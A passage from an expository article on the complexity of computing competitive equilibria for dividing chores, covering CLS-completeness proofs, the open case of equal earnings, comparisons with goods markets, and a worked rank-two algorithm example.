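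They then create one person and one chore for each variable. Person i must earn wᵢ, and dislikes chore i at a rate of wᵢ and every other chore j at a rate of about wⱼ(1 + δCᵢⱼ), where δ is tiny. Writing the equilibrium wages as pⱼ = wⱼ(1 + δzⱼ) recovers the variables:

1. Everyone earns at least seven eighths of their requirement from their own chore. Proving this is the main step.
2. No other chore can therefore pay person i more per unit of disutility than chore i does. Up to a small error, this means zⱼ − zᵢ ≤ Cᵢⱼ.
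3. Person i earns money from chore j only if the two chores pay equally well for their disutility, which means that this limit is reached.
4. Chore i pays wᵢ(1 + δzᵢ) in total, while person i earns wᵢ. The difference, δwᵢzᵢ, must equal what others earn from chore i minus what person i earns from other chores.

These are the first-order conditions of the quadratic program. The money people earn from one another's chores gives the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints. A final linear program removes the small remaining errors and produces an exact first-order point.

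Both proofs are consistent with the experiments with the greedy method. CLS-completeness concerns the hardest problems of each size. The constructions in the proofs also depend on very precise relations between the numbers, which random disutilities and reviewers' bids are unlikely to reproduce.

### Equal earnings are still open

Both proofs use people with unequal earning requirements. Kroer and colleagues need only two requirements, 1 and 2ᵏ, but both occur in every problem they construct. Liu and colleagues use many different requirements and also let the amount vary from chore to chore. Only the different requirements matter, since we can always redefine the unit of a chore to make the amounts equal.

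Replacing a person who must earn 2ᵏ with 2ᵏ identical people who must each earn 1 leaves the equilibrium wages unchanged, because the copies can divide the original person's bundle equally. But the translation would no longer take polynomial time, because k grows with the size of the quadratic program. At k = 50, the replacement would create more than 10¹⁵ people.

The two theorems therefore don't show that the problem with equal earnings is CLS-complete. It belongs to CLS, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it, but one that relies on equal earnings could still exist. Such an algorithm would also handle unequal duties in small whole numbers, such as a full-time worker who must earn twice as much as a half-time one, because each person can be replaced with a small number of identical copies who earn equal amounts.

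### Other markets and other tastes

The table, based on a comparison by Liu and colleagues, shows how chores differ from goods when budgets or earning requirements can be unequal:

| Setting | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets or requirements, additive preferences | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| Fixed budgets or requirements, preferences that change in steps | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
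| Exchange model, additive preferences | polynomial time | PPAD-hard |

Preferences that change in steps, as described for mixed lists, make the problem hard for goods as well.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium for chores is harder in the exchange model than with fixed requirements. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* proved that the problem is PPAD-hard in the exchange model even when an error of one over a polynomial in the problem's size is allowed. With fixed requirements, the greedy method reaches that accuracy in polynomial time.

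With CES disutilities, exact equilibrium wages can be irrational even when all the reported numbers are whole. Kroer and colleagues therefore look for wages at which the total amount of each chore that people choose differs from one unit by at most a given tolerance. They prove that finding such wages is CLS-complete for every fixed rational ρ above 1. The tolerance is part of the input, so a short input can specify an exponentially small error. The result doesn't rule out a fast method for an error of 1 percent.

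### A fast case: two underlying features

Computing an exact equilibrium is fast if the table of disutilities has rank at most two, meaning that every person's row is a combination of the same two rows. This is the case when chores differ only in how long they take and how dirty they are, and each person has their own rate of dislike for time and for dirt. It is also the case whenever there are only two people or two chores. For all such problems, Kroer and colleagues find an exact equilibrium using on the order of nm(n + m) arithmetic operations, even if people have unequal duties.

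Their method depends on putting people and chores in a suitable order. For any two neighboring chores, the ratio of a person's disutility for the first to their disutility for the second must never fall as we go down the list of people. Rank two guarantees that such an order exists. In an example from the paper, with each person required to earn 1, the disutilities are already in order:

| | a | b | c |
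|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mira | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Tom | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The algorithm assigns a person to each boundary between neighboring chores and sets the wages so that this person is indifferent between the two. It starts with Ruth at both boundaries:

1. Ruth dislikes all the chores equally, so the wages are (1, 1, 1). Chores a and b pay 2 in total, and it takes Ruth's and Mira's earnings together to reach 2. The boundary between b and c therefore moves to Mira.
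2. With Ruth at the first boundary and Mira at the second, the wages are (9/8, 9/8, 3/4). Chore a now pays more than Ruth needs, so the first boundary moves to Mira. Chores a and b pay 9/4, which is more than Ruth and Mira need together, so the second moves to Tom.
3. With Mira and Tom at the boundaries, the wages are (3/2, 1, 1/2). Chore a pays 3/2, and a and b together pay 5/2, so neither boundary moves.

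At these wages, Ruth earns 1 by doing two thirds of a. Mira does the rest of a and half of b, and Tom does the other half of b and all of c. The boundaries only move down the list, so there are at most (n − 1)(m − 1) moves.

This fast algorithm also chooses arbitrarily between equilibria. In the running example, with Ruth listed first and a listed before b, it starts at wages of (2/3, 4/3) and stops immediately. Ruth then has a disutility of 3/2 and Tom has 3/4. Reversing both lists gives the opposite result.

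With a rank of three, a suitable order may not exist. Kroer and colleagues show this using the earlier example with 13 equilibria, in which three people each have a disutility of 1 for their own chore and 2 for each of the others. Whichever chore goes in the middle, the person who prefers it has the highest ratio at one boundary and the lowest at the other. The method fails here, even though everyone doing their own chore is an obvious equilibrium.
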